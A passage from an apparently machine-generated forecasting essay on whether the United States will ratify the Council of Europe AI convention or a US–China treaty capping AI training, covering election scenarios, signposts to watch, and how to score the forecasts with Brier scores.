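The November 2028 election is the most informative scheduled event for forecasting ratification of the Council of Europe convention. If a supporter wins, the chance of ratification by the end of 2030 should roughly double, to 16 percent, and the chance by the end of 2035 should rise to about 34 percent. If an opponent wins, the chance by the end of 2030 should fall close to zero, and the chance by the end of 2035 to about 12 percent.

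If Trump un-signed the convention, as he did the Arms Trade Treaty, both figures should fall sharply, although a later president could sign again. If a president sent it to the Senate, ratification would depend mainly on how many Republicans supported it. Ratification by the United Kingdom, Japan or Canada should matter only slightly, since none of them faces the American obstacles. A federal AI statute should matter more, because it would remove the negotiators' main reason for caution.

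For a treaty with China, a forecaster should watch for these changes:

- Formal talks on a numerical limit would raise the chance of a signature, which the weighted forecast takes for granted.
- A court ruling on whether the Defense Production Act reaches AI training would settle much of the uncertainty about the first two years.
- A bill to license large training runs, with sponsors from both parties and a date for a floor vote, would raise the five-year figure most.
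- Public opposition from 34 senators would all but close the Article II route, and its weight should then move to the others.

Another alarming incident should change the forecast less than any of these. In past cases, alarm sped up Senate consent to treaties that governments had already drafted, but no government has yet agreed to a draft AI agreement.

### Scoring the forecasts later

A forecast is worth scoring only if its terms are fixed in advance. For the convention, success means the United States deposits an instrument of ratification, acceptance or approval with the Council of Europe by December 31 of 2030 or 2035. A White House signing ceremony or a Senate vote would not count. Deposits are easy to check because the Dutch Treaty Database keeps a dated log of changes to the list of parties.

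The forecast for a treaty with China can be scored only if both governments sign an agreement with a numerical cap on training. Time is counted from signature, and the test is whether a statute or final rule lets an agency or court punish a company for exceeding the cap. A voluntary pledge would fail the test even if developers kept it, and so would a rule that a court had blocked. Withdrawal before either date counts as a failure but is labeled separately.

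The State Department's monthly reports are the best way to check whether a non-binding understanding exists, and the Congressional Research Service explains the rules for those reports. Many reports arrive late, so a fair scorer of forecasts should wait several months before concluding that an understanding does not exist.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the United States has not ratified the convention by the end of 2030, the 8 percent forecast will score 0.006, and the unadjusted base rate of 33 percent would have scored 0.109. If it has, the scores will be 0.846 and 0.449.

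The adjustment from 33 to 8 percent therefore improves the score by about 0.10 if it is right and worsens it by about 0.40 if it is wrong. It improves the score on average only if the true chance is below about 20 percent. A single outcome cannot show whether the true chance was that low, so the adjustments need testing on many treaties. A researcher could start now by recording forecasts for every treaty pending in the Senate, once with the base rate alone and once with the adjustments, and comparing the scores in 2030.
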